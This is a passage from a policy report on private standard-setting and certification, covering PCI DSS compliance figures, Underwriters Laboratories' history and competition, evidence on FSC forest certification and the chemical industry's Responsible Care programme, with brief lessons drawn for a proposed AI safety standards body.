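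Replacing all of PCI DSS with something this simple would be appealing but difficult. A counterfeit payment happens at a known till on a known day, but a stolen card number may turn up months later in another country, and the merchant that leaked it may be hard to identify. Visa charged Genesco in an attempt to make the source of a leak pay, and the two sides spent three years arguing over whether Genesco was the source.

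### How many merchants comply?

The usual figures come from Verizon, whose consulting arm sells PCI DSS assessments. Verizon had completed 20,000 compliance assessments of various kinds since 2012, according to *Beyond PCI*, a presentation by Breat, one of its managers. The 2024 edition is the newest available and covers assessments up to 2023.

| Year | Organisations meeting every requirement | Average share of controls missing |
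|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The figures in the middle column are very low, but a single missed scan is enough to fail. Assessors took these measurements at an interim check, some months before the yearly assessment that counts. Nearly all the organisations had passed a previous assessment, so the figures show how many had kept every control in place since then. The average organisation had more than 95% of its controls in place in 2023. That was better than in 2015, even though more than three times as many organisations had a perfect score that year.

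The samples also seem to be very small. The percentages in the 2024 edition fit a sample of 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023, which would make the headline rates 11 out of 34 and 9 out of 63. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the true rate for 2022 could be anywhere from about 19% to 49%, and they were not random, since all were customers of Verizon or five other assessment firms. Verizon says that it doesn't know what share of the world's assessments it covers and that "bias undoubtedly exists". It also has a commercial interest in saying that compliance is hard to maintain, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

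In 2023, 90.5% of organisations fully met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over public networks, but only 47.6% met the one on regular security testing. Testing had the lowest rate of full compliance in every year from 2014 to 2023, and the largest single gap in 2023 was in the scans for weaknesses. Encryption mostly keeps working once someone has set it up, whereas someone has to remember to run a scan four times a year and someone else has to fix what it finds.

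*Weak Enforcement* takes Verizon's 32.4% as the compliance rate for PCI DSS, compares it with 87% for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and attributes much of the difference to weak penalties. The comparison doesn't work because the 87% is calculated from the number of fines, which was 493 in 2022 among some 37 million organisations. The calculation multiplies that rate by 10,000 and subtracts the result from one. Multiplying by 1,000 would have given 99%, and by 100,000 a negative number. By this measure, compliance would be 100% if the regulator never fined anyone. The card networks' penalties may well be too weak, but this comparison is not evidence of that.

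### Does the standard prevent breaches?

The standard probably prevents some theft of card data. Thieves can't steal security codes from storage if merchants delete them, and patching closes holes that attackers are known to use. But nobody has cleanly measured how much difference the standard makes.

The effect of PCI DSS on breaches is hard to measure, partly because the standard applies to practically every business that takes cards, leaving no obvious comparison group. Compliant merchants can still be compared with the rest, and eWeek cites a 2010 Verizon analysis in which companies that had suffered a breach were far less likely to have complied. But this comparison suffers from self-selection, since a company that keeps up with its scans probably has a better security team in general.

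Timing makes this worse, because investigators examine a company after a breach, when they know something failed and are looking for the cause. Companies that haven't had a breach are rarely examined this closely, and some of them would fail. Critics have the opposite complaint, that companies suffered notable breaches after passing their assessments. Both observations can be true, and neither shows how many breaches the standard prevented.

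Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Chip cards and new kinds of attack arrived and online shopping grew while the standard was changing, and companies don't discover every breach or report all the ones they find.

It may be possible to run a better test by comparing breaches at merchants just above and just below Visa's threshold of 6 million transactions. A merchant with 6.1 million transactions faces an outside assessment and one with 5.9 million may not, although the two are otherwise much alike. If enough merchants are near the threshold, the comparison would give a fair estimate of the assessment's effect on breaches. It would require data on merchants' transactions, compliance and breaches, much of which the networks and banks hold and have little reason to publish.

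### Version 4.0

The council published version 4.0, the biggest revision since the standard began, in March 2022. Merchants could keep using the old version until 31 March 2024. Version 4.0 added 64 requirements, of which 13 applied at once to anyone assessed under it. The other 51 became binding on 31 March 2025, three years after publication. In *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, a presentation for the council, Sutcliffe (2023) said the dates would not change. They did not, although Verizon reports that several organisations were still moving to the new version after the first deadline.

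The council did compromise on what it required. Two of the new requirements concern scripts, the small programs that run on a shop's payment page. Criminals had learned to tamper with them and copy card details as customers typed. A 2018 attack of this kind on a global airline affected 380,000 transactions. Merchants now had to keep a list of these scripts, authorise each one and watch for changes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Coffee with the Council Podcast* acknowledged that smaller merchants found this hard. In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the council dropped both requirements from its short questionnaire for online shops that outsource their payments. Those shops instead had to confirm that their sites were not open to such attacks. This is easier to write on a form, but shops may not find it any easier to know whether it is true.

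Version 4.0.1, a minor revision, is the only version of the standard in force in 2026. The PCI Security Standards Council asked for comments on it from 3 June to 20 July, as the first step towards the next version, according to its *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1*. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before downloading the document, and merchants have long complained that they get too little say. Three years' notice is reasonable for a shop that has to replace its tills, but a frontier AI developer can release several generations of models in that time. A standards body for AI would have to give much shorter notice or write rules that don't depend on the details of current models.

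## How did a private laboratory's mark become a condition of selling electrical products?

Electrical equipment was new and changing quickly in the 1890s, and fire insurers began paying someone to test it before there were many standards to test it against. In 1893 Chicago held a world's fair with miles of electric wiring in buildings made of plaster and jute. The insurers had considered refusing to cover it, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (now UL). They sent for William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers. Merrill had already suggested to his employers that someone should test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they had turned him down. He checked the fair's wiring, and partly because of his work the insurers agreed to cover the fair.

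Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station in 1894, with $350 of equipment. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, two regional associations of fire insurers supported it. Some makers of electrical equipment did too, and the insurers' national association soon began contributing. The laboratory published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*.

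Fire insurers pay when faulty wiring causes a fire, so they benefit from safer electrical equipment even though they don't sell it. A single insurer would have had less reason to fund testing, because safer equipment would also have saved its competitors money. That is probably why insurers' associations funded the laboratory.

Insurers also knew a lot about how fires started, because every claim left a record. Through the national association, Merrill could draw on hundreds of insurance companies and thousands of insured properties. UL later printed accounts of electrical fires and accidents in its newsletter, partly for its own test engineers.

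UL and the insurers' association separated their finances in 1917. The association feared being drawn into lawsuits over products UL had tested, and Merrill wanted to end the impression that insurers ran the laboratory. After that, UL depended on fees from manufacturers, though an insurance manager chaired its board until 1938. In the 1970s UL's president, Baron Whitaker, called accident information the "missing link" in product safety. He said manufacturers resisted stricter requirements unless someone could show that their products were causing accidents.

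### Testing an electric iron

A company that wanted UL's approval for an electric iron in 1916 sent in a description, and UL replied with the number of samples it needed. The company paid whether or not the iron passed. Testing took about a month on average.

UL's engineers tested each type of product against minimum requirements they had developed through repeated tests of similar products. They often destroyed the samples. They heated and dropped safes, and exposed roofs to flames and an artificial hurricane. One engineer described the method as "we give it hell." The obvious danger with an iron is that someone leaves it on, and a laboratory can easily test for that by heating the iron for a set time and checking whether anything around it catches fire.

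A council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, reviewed the results. If the iron passed, UL announced it in bulletins to insurers. About half of all products failed. UL would not advise a company on how to fix a failed product, which kept its engineers from having to judge their own advice. But the company could read the standard, change the iron and pay for another test.

A dishonest company could still submit well-made samples and then sell something cheaper. UL had started a label service in 1906 to prevent this. Its inspectors used a handbook written for each product, checked the first batch at the factory and kept returning. In 1977 UL made 254,000 unannounced factory inspections and issued 2 billion marks, or one visit for roughly every 8,000 marks. So few visits could be enough because a factory makes thousands of irons to one design, and an inspector who finds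 the wrong cord on one has probably found a problem with the whole batch.

UL's contract with a manufacturer lets it withdraw the mark, and trademark law lets it act against anyone who uses the mark without permission. But UL cannot order products off the shelves. The Federal Register's *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988), a rule from the workplace safety agency OSHA, records UL's view that it had no delegated authority over recalls and OSHA's agreement with that view.

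Some sellers print the mark on products they never submitted for testing. US Customs seized more than 2 million products in 1997 during a campaign against counterfeit UL marks. Underwriters Laboratories puts counterfeits at less than 0.01% of the 14 billion marks on new products that year, but the seized products alone equal about 0.014% of that total.

This process depends on a test that gives much the same result whoever runs it. Around 1920, UL's schedule for how hot a test furnace had to be at each point in a test became a US standard, so engineers could compare a wall tested in Chicago with one tested in New York. A manufacturer can use such a test to try out a product before paying for certification, and can settle a dispute with the certifier by burning another sample.

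Even a good test can only find hazards that someone has thought to look for. Merrill's first official test, in March 1894, was of asbestos paper, which he found fireproof but no good as electrical insulation. Over the following decades, UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Their fire tests could not have shown that its dust damaged people's lungs.

Copies of an AI model are identical, so an auditor would have less need than UL to check each batch. Testing the model is the harder problem. In the Federal Register rule, OSHA distinguished routine tests against a published standard from "experimental" tests of new products that existing standards don't fit. Experimental tests can rely on unwritten engineering judgement, and OSHA warned that a laboratory good at routine testing might not be able to do them. Tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities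 are still mostly experimental in this sense.

### How a voluntary mark became hard to avoid

The United States has no general law requiring electrical products to carry the UL mark. A 1971 Chicago Tribune article, quoted in UL's history, said a manufacturer could sell a family an electric cooker that had not passed any safety test. The mark became nearly compulsory because several groups separately asked for it, each for its own reasons.

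One source of pressure was the installation codes that cities and states adopted, especially the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes. The association used UL's test results in its codes, and Merrill was its president in 1910 and 1911 while also running UL. Under these codes a local authority, often an electrical inspector, decides whether equipment is acceptable. An inspector can't short-circuit a fuse box on site to test whether it catches fire, so it is more practical to look for a laboratory's mark. An electrician who installs unlisted equipment may have to remove it. UL helped by distributing directories of approved products, and in 1977 it supplied more than 100,000 directories and supplements to local authorities and others.

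Inspectors rarely see appliances such as toasters, because owners plug them in after the inspection. Retailers have more influence over these products. By 2003, when the hardware chain Lowe's made UL its preferred certifier, UL was courting large retailers because they could create demand for certified products. Insurers that covered manufacturers against lawsuits also wanted evidence of testing, according to the Federal Register. The main association of electrical manufacturers told OSHA that several companies would not make any product without an independent laboratory's listing.

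Federal workplace rules came much later, after Congress created OSHA in 1970. The agency's safety rules named UL and another laboratory, Factory Mutual, in 23 places. Some of these rules allowed no alternative. For example, any fire extinguisher on a vehicle carrying explosives needed approval from one of the two laboratories.

OSHA's rules covered only about a tenth, by value, of the products that laboratories tested for safety. The agency estimated in 1988 that these products were worth $20 billion to $30 billion, and that its standards affected $2 billion to $3 billion of that. A single mark satisfied inspectors, shops, insurers and employers, and although a manufacturer could perhaps do without one of these groups, few could do without them all.

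UL was more than 75 years old when OSHA was founded, so a standards body can start without most of the institutions that will later require its certification. That is mildly encouraging for SAFA, but insurers used UL's results from the beginning, and UL had decades to persuade everyone else.

### What happened when UL got competitors

OSHA estimated that $70 million to $100 million a year was spent on testing connected with its rules, and UL collected about $50 million of that. Other laboratories complained that the rules cost them business. One of them, MET of Baltimore, sued, and in a 1983 settlement OSHA agreed to work on a rule removing the two laboratories' names from its regulations. More than four years later it had not finished. MET sued again, and in December 1987 a judge gave the agency 120 days to finish.

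The rule that followed replaced the names with the term "nationally recognized testing laboratory". To qualify, a laboratory must:

- have the staff and equipment to test each type of product it approves
- inspect factories where needed, and check that companies use its mark properly
- be completely independent of the companies that make, sell or use the products
- produce unbiased reports and handle complaints fairly

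OSHA had considered letting laboratories declare that they met the criteria. It dropped the idea and became the accreditor itself after people warned that incompetent laboratories would take advantage of self-declaration and that employers could not easily tell which approvals were reliable. UL and Factory Mutual had temporary recognition for five years and then had to apply for renewal.

In 1989, MET became the first laboratory recognised under the new programme. By 2019, OSHA was publishing decisions on UL, MET, TUV Rheinland and SGS in the same series of notices. The newcomers could test products against standards UL had spent decades writing, which made entering the market much cheaper.

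OSHA expected competition to bring lower fees and shorter waits. It also pointed out that testing is a very small part of what most products cost, while a product stuck in a laboratory earns nothing, so laboratories probably compete more on speed than on price. This fits UL's own account, in which the company admits that its service had been poor and says it introduced a fast-track option.

UL also lost some expertise through its response. Between 2001 and 2004 a new president, Loring Knoblauch, cut 2,400 jobs and eventually hired 2,500 new people. By the end of that period nearly half the staff had worked there for less than four years, and UL later had to rehire some of the people it had dismissed.

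It is harder to know whether competition made products easier to certify. A manufacturer that expects trouble at one laboratory can now try another, because OSHA accepts the mark of any laboratory it has recognised for that type of product. A careless laboratory might therefore attract customers for some time before OSHA noticed.

### The non-profit and its listed company

UL was a non-profit that wrote standards and charged for testing. In 2011 its trustees approved a plan to move testing, inspection and certification into a for-profit company, while standards and research stayed with the non-profit. At first the non-profit owned all of the company's shares, and UL's leaders stressed that the change would not enrich directors or officers.

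The company, UL Solutions, listed its shares in New York in April 2024 at $28 each. UL Standards & Engagement (2024), the non-profit that now writes the standards, sold all the shares on offer, receiving $1.03 billion for 19.4% of its holding. It said it would spend the money on standards, public advocacy and safety research. It also kept shares with extra votes. Those votes will expire after seven years, or sooner if the non-profit's stake falls below 35%, according to IFR's *UL Solutions prices upsized NYSE IPO at US$28*.

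The share price had risen 93% by September, when the non-profit offered another 20 million shares, according to Bloomberg's *UL backer to sell 20 million shares after stock nearly doubles* (2024). In November 2026 UL Solutions agreed to buy back a further $130 million of shares from the non-profit, at about $79 each. The non-profit was still the majority owner, according to secwatch.observer's *UL Solutions to acquire Worldly Holdings for $350M* (2026).

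This structure formally separates the standard setter from the certifier, as the MSC's fish label does. But UL's standard setter owns most of a certifier and pays for some of its own work by selling that certifier's shares, whereas the MSC doesn't own the companies that certify fisheries. UL's standard setter therefore has a financial interest in standards that require more testing, though competing laboratories would do some of that testing.

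People who worry about profit in testing point out that manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory. A laboratory that fails half of what it tests, as UL did in 1916, could lose customers to one that fails a quarter. Shareholders would see the lost fees within months, while a fire caused by a lenient test might come years later or never be traced to the laboratory.

UL Solutions does face pressure to keep its approvals reliable. Its business depends mostly on trust in the mark, because manufacturers would have little reason to pay for it if inspectors and shops stopped believing in it. Lawsuits are also a threat, and they already worried the insurers in 1917. But both pressures work best when a failure is public and easy to trace. Fires often destroy the evidence, and one bad approval is easy to miss among billions of marks.

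Competition has probably changed UL's incentives more than its conversion to a for-profit company. UL had depended on manufacturers' fees for most of a century before the conversion, and critics called it "too close to the companies whose products it tests" while it was still a non-profit. But before OSHA's 1988 rule, a manufacturer that disliked UL's decision had few other laboratories to turn to.

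### Does certification prevent fires?

UL's history credits the laboratory with preventing "untold thousands of injuries and deaths", but this is a guess. OSHA concluded in 1988 that the existing system had produced safe products, but it cited no fire or injury rates. It also conceded that it had no quantitative basis for showing that its new rule would do more good than harm.

Testing must have prevented some fires. In 1903, a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, which had advertised itself as fireproof, killed 602 people. The safety curtain was supposed to be asbestos, but later tests showed that it contained highly flammable wood pulp. The extinguishers were cheap tubes of baking soda. A laboratory could have exposed both problems with quick, simple tests. The high failure rate in UL's 1916 tests also suggests that they were catching bad products, although some may have failed for minor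 reasons.

It is much harder to say how many fires certification prevents. Sprinklers, smoke alarms and better building materials spread over the same decades, so a fall in fire deaths could have many causes. Comparing certified products with uncertified ones can also mislead, because the manufacturers that choose to seek certification may be the ones that would make safer products anyway.

The installation codes may allow a fairer comparison, since cities and states adopted them at different times. Even then, any drop in electrical fires might be partly due to local inspectors, who check the wiring as well as the marks.

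## Does forest certification change how forests are managed?

Researchers have studied forest certification much more closely than electrical marks, partly because satellites photograph both certified and uncertified forests. In Central Africa, large animals appear to be much more common on land logged by certified companies than on neighbouring land logged by uncertified ones. The evidence that certification reduces deforestation is much weaker.

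### From a failed treaty to a label

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a treaty to stop deforestation. In 1993 a group of environmentalists, businesses and community leaders met in Toronto and founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) as a private alternative. *Notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2021), by FSC's first executive director, traces the idea to 1987 to 1990 and to groups such as Friends of the Earth and the Ecological Trading Company, a timber importer.

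Some campaigners had been asking people to boycott timber. FSC's American branch argues that boycotts backfired because they made forest land less valuable. An owner who can't sell timber has more reason to clear the land for cattle or crops. A label would let people buy wood from well-run forests instead of avoiding timber altogether.

Few shoppers ask where their wood comes from, so campaigners pressured large retailers, which they could embarrass. In the United States, the Rainforest Action Network protested against the home improvement chain Home Depot, which promised in 1999 to stop selling wood from endangered forests and to give preference to certified wood. Lowe's, which later made UL its preferred certifier, followed in 2000. The British chain B&Q had backed FSC from the start.

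The loss of a forest did not cost Home Depot money in the way that a house fire caused by a faulty iron costs an insurer money. Campaigners had to give the company something to lose by threatening its reputation. The pressure on timber companies therefore depends on campaigners staying focused on the issue.

### Who votes, and who follows the wood

FSC has more than 1,000 member organisations and individuals. According to FSC's *Governance*, its economic, social and environmental chambers each have a third of the votes. Members from richer and poorer countries split each chamber's votes equally. Within each half, organisations hold 90% of the votes and individuals 10%.

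With these weights, a group can't increase its share of the votes by recruiting members. If 300 more sawmills from rich countries joined, their group would still have a sixth of the votes, and each sawmill's vote would count for less. The founders disagreed about whether companies should vote at all, and initially gave them a quarter of the votes. FSC raised this to a third in 1996.

A forest certificate covers a piece of land and how its manager runs it. The certifier checks the forest against ten principles, which include obeying the law, respecting Indigenous peoples' rights and protecting forests of high conservation value. The certificate lasts five years, and the certifier inspects the forest every year.

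A chain-of-custody certificate covers a company that processes or trades the wood. It is supposed to connect a labelled product to a certified forest, but the connection often exists only in the accounts. Sawmills find it expensive to keep certified and uncertified logs apart, so FSC lets them mix the two. The uncertified part must be "controlled wood", which has passed a more basic check meant to exclude illegal timber and wood from a few other unacceptable sources.

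Suppose a mill buys 60 lorry loads of certified logs and 40 of uncertified "controlled wood". Under FSC's credit system, it can sell about 60% of its planks with the "FSC Mix" label, whichever logs they came from. Someone who buys a labelled plank has supported certified forestry somewhere, but the plank may have come from an uncertified forest. Investigators have also found illegal timber under valid certificates.

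FSC's statutes make it responsible for having certifiers evaluated and accredited. The accreditor, Assurance Services International, grew out of FSC's accreditation unit, so its ties to FSC are closer than those to the fish label.

### The rival programmes

Companies that objected to FSC's rules, or to giving environmental groups a vote, could start their own programme. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. At first, its members reported on their own compliance.

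European forestry associations set up the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. In *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues describe it as a more flexible, industry-friendly alternative to FSC. Many of its supporters were families with small forests, who could reasonably complain that FSC's audits suited large companies better. PEFC endorses national programmes that meet its benchmark, and it endorsed SFI in 2005.

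PEFC now covers about twice as much forest as FSC. Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer's *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* gives PEFC's area as 300 million hectares in 2023, while FSC's own history gives its current area as over 150 million. FSC had more than 200 million in 2019, before it suspended its certificates in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. Some forests have both certificates. Counting those forests once, the two programmes covered about 426 million hectares in 2019, roughly a tenth of the world's forests.

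FSC's rivals gave companies an alternative, which may have weakened certification. In the inequality for when a firm obeys, the reward that FSC can take away is only the difference in value between its label and the next best one. If a sawmill could keep most of its customers with a PEFC label, it would lose little by leaving FSC, so FSC would find it hard to demand much more than PEFC does. The remaining differences between the two fit this reading. FSC sets one minimum for the whole world, whereas PEFC's national bodies write their own standards, which can end up close to what the industry already does. FSC also has stricter rules on auditors' independence.

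The rivals' rule changes support the opposite view. SFI moved from self-reporting to outside audits. PEFC, like FSC, now prohibits illegal logging and the conversion of forests to other uses. Dröge and colleagues cite research that found some convergence between FSC and PEFC. The rivals probably changed more than FSC did, because environmental groups and some retailers still treated FSC as the benchmark and would not have been satisfied with a programme that looked much worse.

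On balance, FSC seems to have made its rivals stricter, at least in their written standards. But nobody knows how strict FSC would have become without them. AI developers could also split between rival standards. Meta and most open-source developers will probably be outside SAFA's first round of evaluations, and they could back an easier standard of their own.

### Comparing countries

FSC's critics, some of them academics, say it has had little or no effect on tropical deforestation, the problem that led to its creation. Yale Environment 360's *Greenwashed Timber* sets out their case. The broadest recent studies seem to support them. Dröge and colleagues found no significant link between a country's certified area and its forest loss, for either FSC or PEFC, in data from more than 113 countries between 2005 and 2019. Taylor and colleagues found much the same for 2013 to 2023.

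These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose 5% of a country's forest is certified, and certification halves the rate of loss there. If the forests are otherwise alike, the country's total loss falls by 2.5%. A drop that small would be very hard to notice when the world's yearly losses vary between 21 million and 32 million hectares, partly because of fires. Taylor and colleagues also count any clearing of the tree canopy as loss, including legal felling where the forest will grow back.

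### Indonesia, Mexico and Central Africa

Comparisons of individual forests are more informative. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) matched 67 villages whose land overlapped four certified logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, with 33 villages in uncertified concessions that had similar terrain, poverty and access to markets. The study compared the change in forest cover from 2000 to 2006, before most of the certificates were issued, with the change from 2006 to 2008.

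Forest cover did about 5 percentage points better in the certified villages than in the others. Reports of air pollution fell by 31 percentage points, and respiratory infections by a similar amount, relative to the other villages. But the area of forest around gaps in the canopy grew by about 4 square kilometres per village, probably because of selective logging.

The forest result is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points, and with only four certified concessions, one unusual company could have a large influence. The published formula also subtracts the loss over two years from the loss over six, without converting either to a yearly rate. A village that loses 2 points of forest every year scores 12 − 4 = 8, and one that loses 1 point every year scores 6 − 2 = 4. The village losing forest twice as fast would look 4 points better, even though neither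 had changed its behaviour. Matching similar villages makes this kind of error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found that certification had no detectable effect on deforestation in Mexico. An earlier version, a 2015 working paper, covered 64 forests that were certified at some point and 2,946 that never were. It used satellite images to measure clearing in each forest from 2001 to 2012. It matched similar forests and also compared each forest with itself in other years, so a permanent advantage such as a remote location could not distort the result.

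In the working paper's main estimates, clearing was 18% to 33% higher in years with a certificate, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The matched sample is compatible with anything from roughly a quarter less clearing to about 80% more, so it doesn't rule out a useful benefit. There was also little clearing to prevent, since the average forest lost only 0.1% of its area a year.

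The most encouraging result concerns animals. Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, paired seven certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven similar uncertified ones nearby. They set up 474 automatic cameras, which took nearly 1.3 million photographs. The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The difference was much larger for big animals:

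| Animal's weight | Encounters in certified concessions, relative to uncertified |
|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times as many |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times as many |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times as many |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |

One would expect this pattern if certification reduces hunting. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, and hunters mostly prefer large animals, which breed slowly. Certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers other meat and send out rangers. The researchers also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions.

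But Zwerts and colleagues had no photographs from before certification. The seven certified concessions belonged to only five companies, which may have protected wildlife better even before they were certified. The matching accounted for differences in land, such as distance from roads and villages, but not for differences in management. Certification probably helped, given how well the pattern fits the anti-hunting rules, but some of the 2.7-fold difference may have existed beforehand.

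*FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias, Cagnacci and Rosalino, 2024) reviewed studies from around the world and found a neutral overall effect on the abundance of animals and plants. This need not contradict the African result, because an average across many species can hide a benefit to the few that people hunt.

### Why the results differ

Dröge and colleagues also collected earlier results from individual countries, which vary widely:

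| Place | What researchers measured | Result for certified forests |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Conversion of natural forest to plantations | 13% less |
| Brazilian Amazon | Likelihood of deforestation | Lower |
| Peru, three regions | Forest loss | 0.1% less in one region |
| Cameroon, four regions | Forest loss | 0.03% less in one region |
| Peruvian Amazon, logging concessions | Deforestation | No difference |
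| Sweden | Forest degradation | No reduction under FSC or PEFC |
| Northern Russia | Timber volumes and large clear-cuts | Similar to uncertified forests |

The effect of certification depends largely on whether the certified company controls the cause of the damage. A logging company can close its own roads, and a Chilean plantation company can decide not to replace natural forest with plantations. But farming causes a large share of the world's forest loss, and a logging company may be unable to keep farmers out. A landowner who plans to turn a forest into pasture is also unlikely to apply for certification.

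The forests where management could improve most are usually the least likely to get certified. A Swedish forest owner already has to follow strict forestry and labour laws, so the main extra cost may be the audit. A logging company in a country with weak enforcement might first have to hire rangers, build decent housing for its workers and settle land disputes. About 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America, although the founders of certification were mainly worried about the tropics.

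The same thing happens within countries. In Mexico, the groups promoting certification deliberately started with forests that were already well run. A later study of more than 1,000 corrections that inspectors demanded from 35 Mexican forests found that most concerned minor procedural matters. Blackman and colleagues contrast this with a study of 129 certified operations in 21 countries, where most corrections required substantive changes in practice. Rainforest Alliance published that study and ran the certification programme it examined, so it had an interest in the result. But the study's sample was much broader than the Mexican one, and both findings could be right.

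FSC cites the Brazilian research as evidence that certification can be especially powerful where governance is weak and the pressure to clear land is high. But Ebeling and Yasué, who conducted interviews in Ecuador and Bolivia, thought certification was unlikely to bring large environmental benefits in countries that can't govern their forests well, according to a summary by Blackman and colleagues. Certification may well achieve more in each forest it covers in these countries, but cover very few forests.

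AI developers could face the same problem. The three companies planning SAFA already publish safety frameworks, so they could all earn certification under a standard close to their current practice while changing very little.

### Does certified wood sell for more?

Certified wood sometimes sells for more, but there is no standard premium. Kollert and Lagan reported in 2007 that certified tropical logs from Sabah, Malaysia, sold for about 2% to 56% more, with the highest premiums for high-quality hardwood meant for export. Ordinary timber sold locally may earn nothing extra, since local buyers often don't ask for a certificate.

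Even a decent premium may not cover the cost of certification for a small forest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certification costs $15,000 a year and adds 5% to a timber price of $100 per cubic metre. A forest that sells 1,000 cubic metres a year would earn an extra $5,000, less than the certificate costs, while one that sells 20,000 would earn an extra $100,000. This helps explain why the certified forests in the Mexican working paper averaged about 19,000 hectares and the others about 3,000.

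Access to customers can matter more than price. Forest managers in the Mexican state of Durango wanted certificates so that they could sell to Europe, while government incentives did more to encourage certification in the south. At least 100 Mexican forests have had an FSC certificate at some point since 1996, but only 48 still had one in 2015. Many owners presumably decided that the benefits no longer justified the cost.

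### The European Union's own rule

The EU's deforestation regulation does not depend on customers choosing certified wood. It bars companies from selling wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya, or many products made from them, if they come from land deforested after 2020. It also bars the sale of wood if harvesting it degraded the forest after that date.

The EU has postponed its Deforestation Regulation more than once. 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026* reports that the European Commission's review in May kept the December 2026 start date. EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) describes July measures about which products the law covers. At the end of October, the law was still due to take effect on 30 December, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026).

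Under the regulation, a certificate is not proof of compliance. An importer may use information from a certification programme to assess the risk that its wood breaks the rules, but it remains legally responsible for its own checks. It also needs the coordinates of the land where the trees grew, which it can't get from an FSC Mix label because the wood may have come from a different forest. Chain-of-custody records should still make the work easier, since a certified company already has to track its suppliers.

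## Can competing firms police one another?

Campaigners pushed timber companies into certification and now hold a share of the votes on its rules. American chemical makers and nuclear operators instead tried to discipline each other within their own industries, in each case after one company's accident had turned the public against the whole industry. In the early 1990s, members of the chemical industry's programme cut their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies did. Nuclear plants became much safer, but a federal regulator could also close them.

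### Why one firm's accident matters to the rest

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies had no part in it, but industry polls found that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

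A shared reputation gives every company a reason to want its rivals to behave, but a much weaker reason to behave itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 million filter at one plant would spare the whole industry $5 million in lost goodwill. A company with 2% of the industry's sales would gain only about $100,000, so it wouldn't buy the filter, while a company with 30% would gain $1.5 million and would buy it. King and Lenox make this argument about Du Pont, which was large enough that it could profit from improving the industry's reputation even if smaller companies contributed nothing. Those smaller companies need someone to check on them and make them pay their share.

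### A code with no penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Its members, about 180 companies that made most of America's chemicals by volume, had to accept the programme to stay in the association. Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning, pollution and transport.

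The codes covered procedures and specialist staff but left the results to each company. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a dirty process or by using less paper in its offices.

Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the form. The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. It relied mainly on embarrassment, for instance when a company's poor progress came up at a meeting of chief executives. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far rivals can go in punishing one another.

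### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the emissions reports that 3,606 chemical plants filed with the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report to the government. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated, for each sector and year, how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit, and scored each plant on the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate.

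Members were dirtier than similar firms at the start. King and Lenox had expected dirtier firms to choose to join, but most of the first members had presumably joined the association before Responsible Care existed, so the difference doesn't show that polluters joined the programme to hide. King and Lenox also didn't find dirty companies rushing to join later.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members after adjustment for where each firm started. The gap was about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. Without the adjustment, the two groups improved at almost the same rate. Dirtier firms tend to improve faster, partly because they have easier fixes available, so the members, which started out dirtier, should have been catching up.

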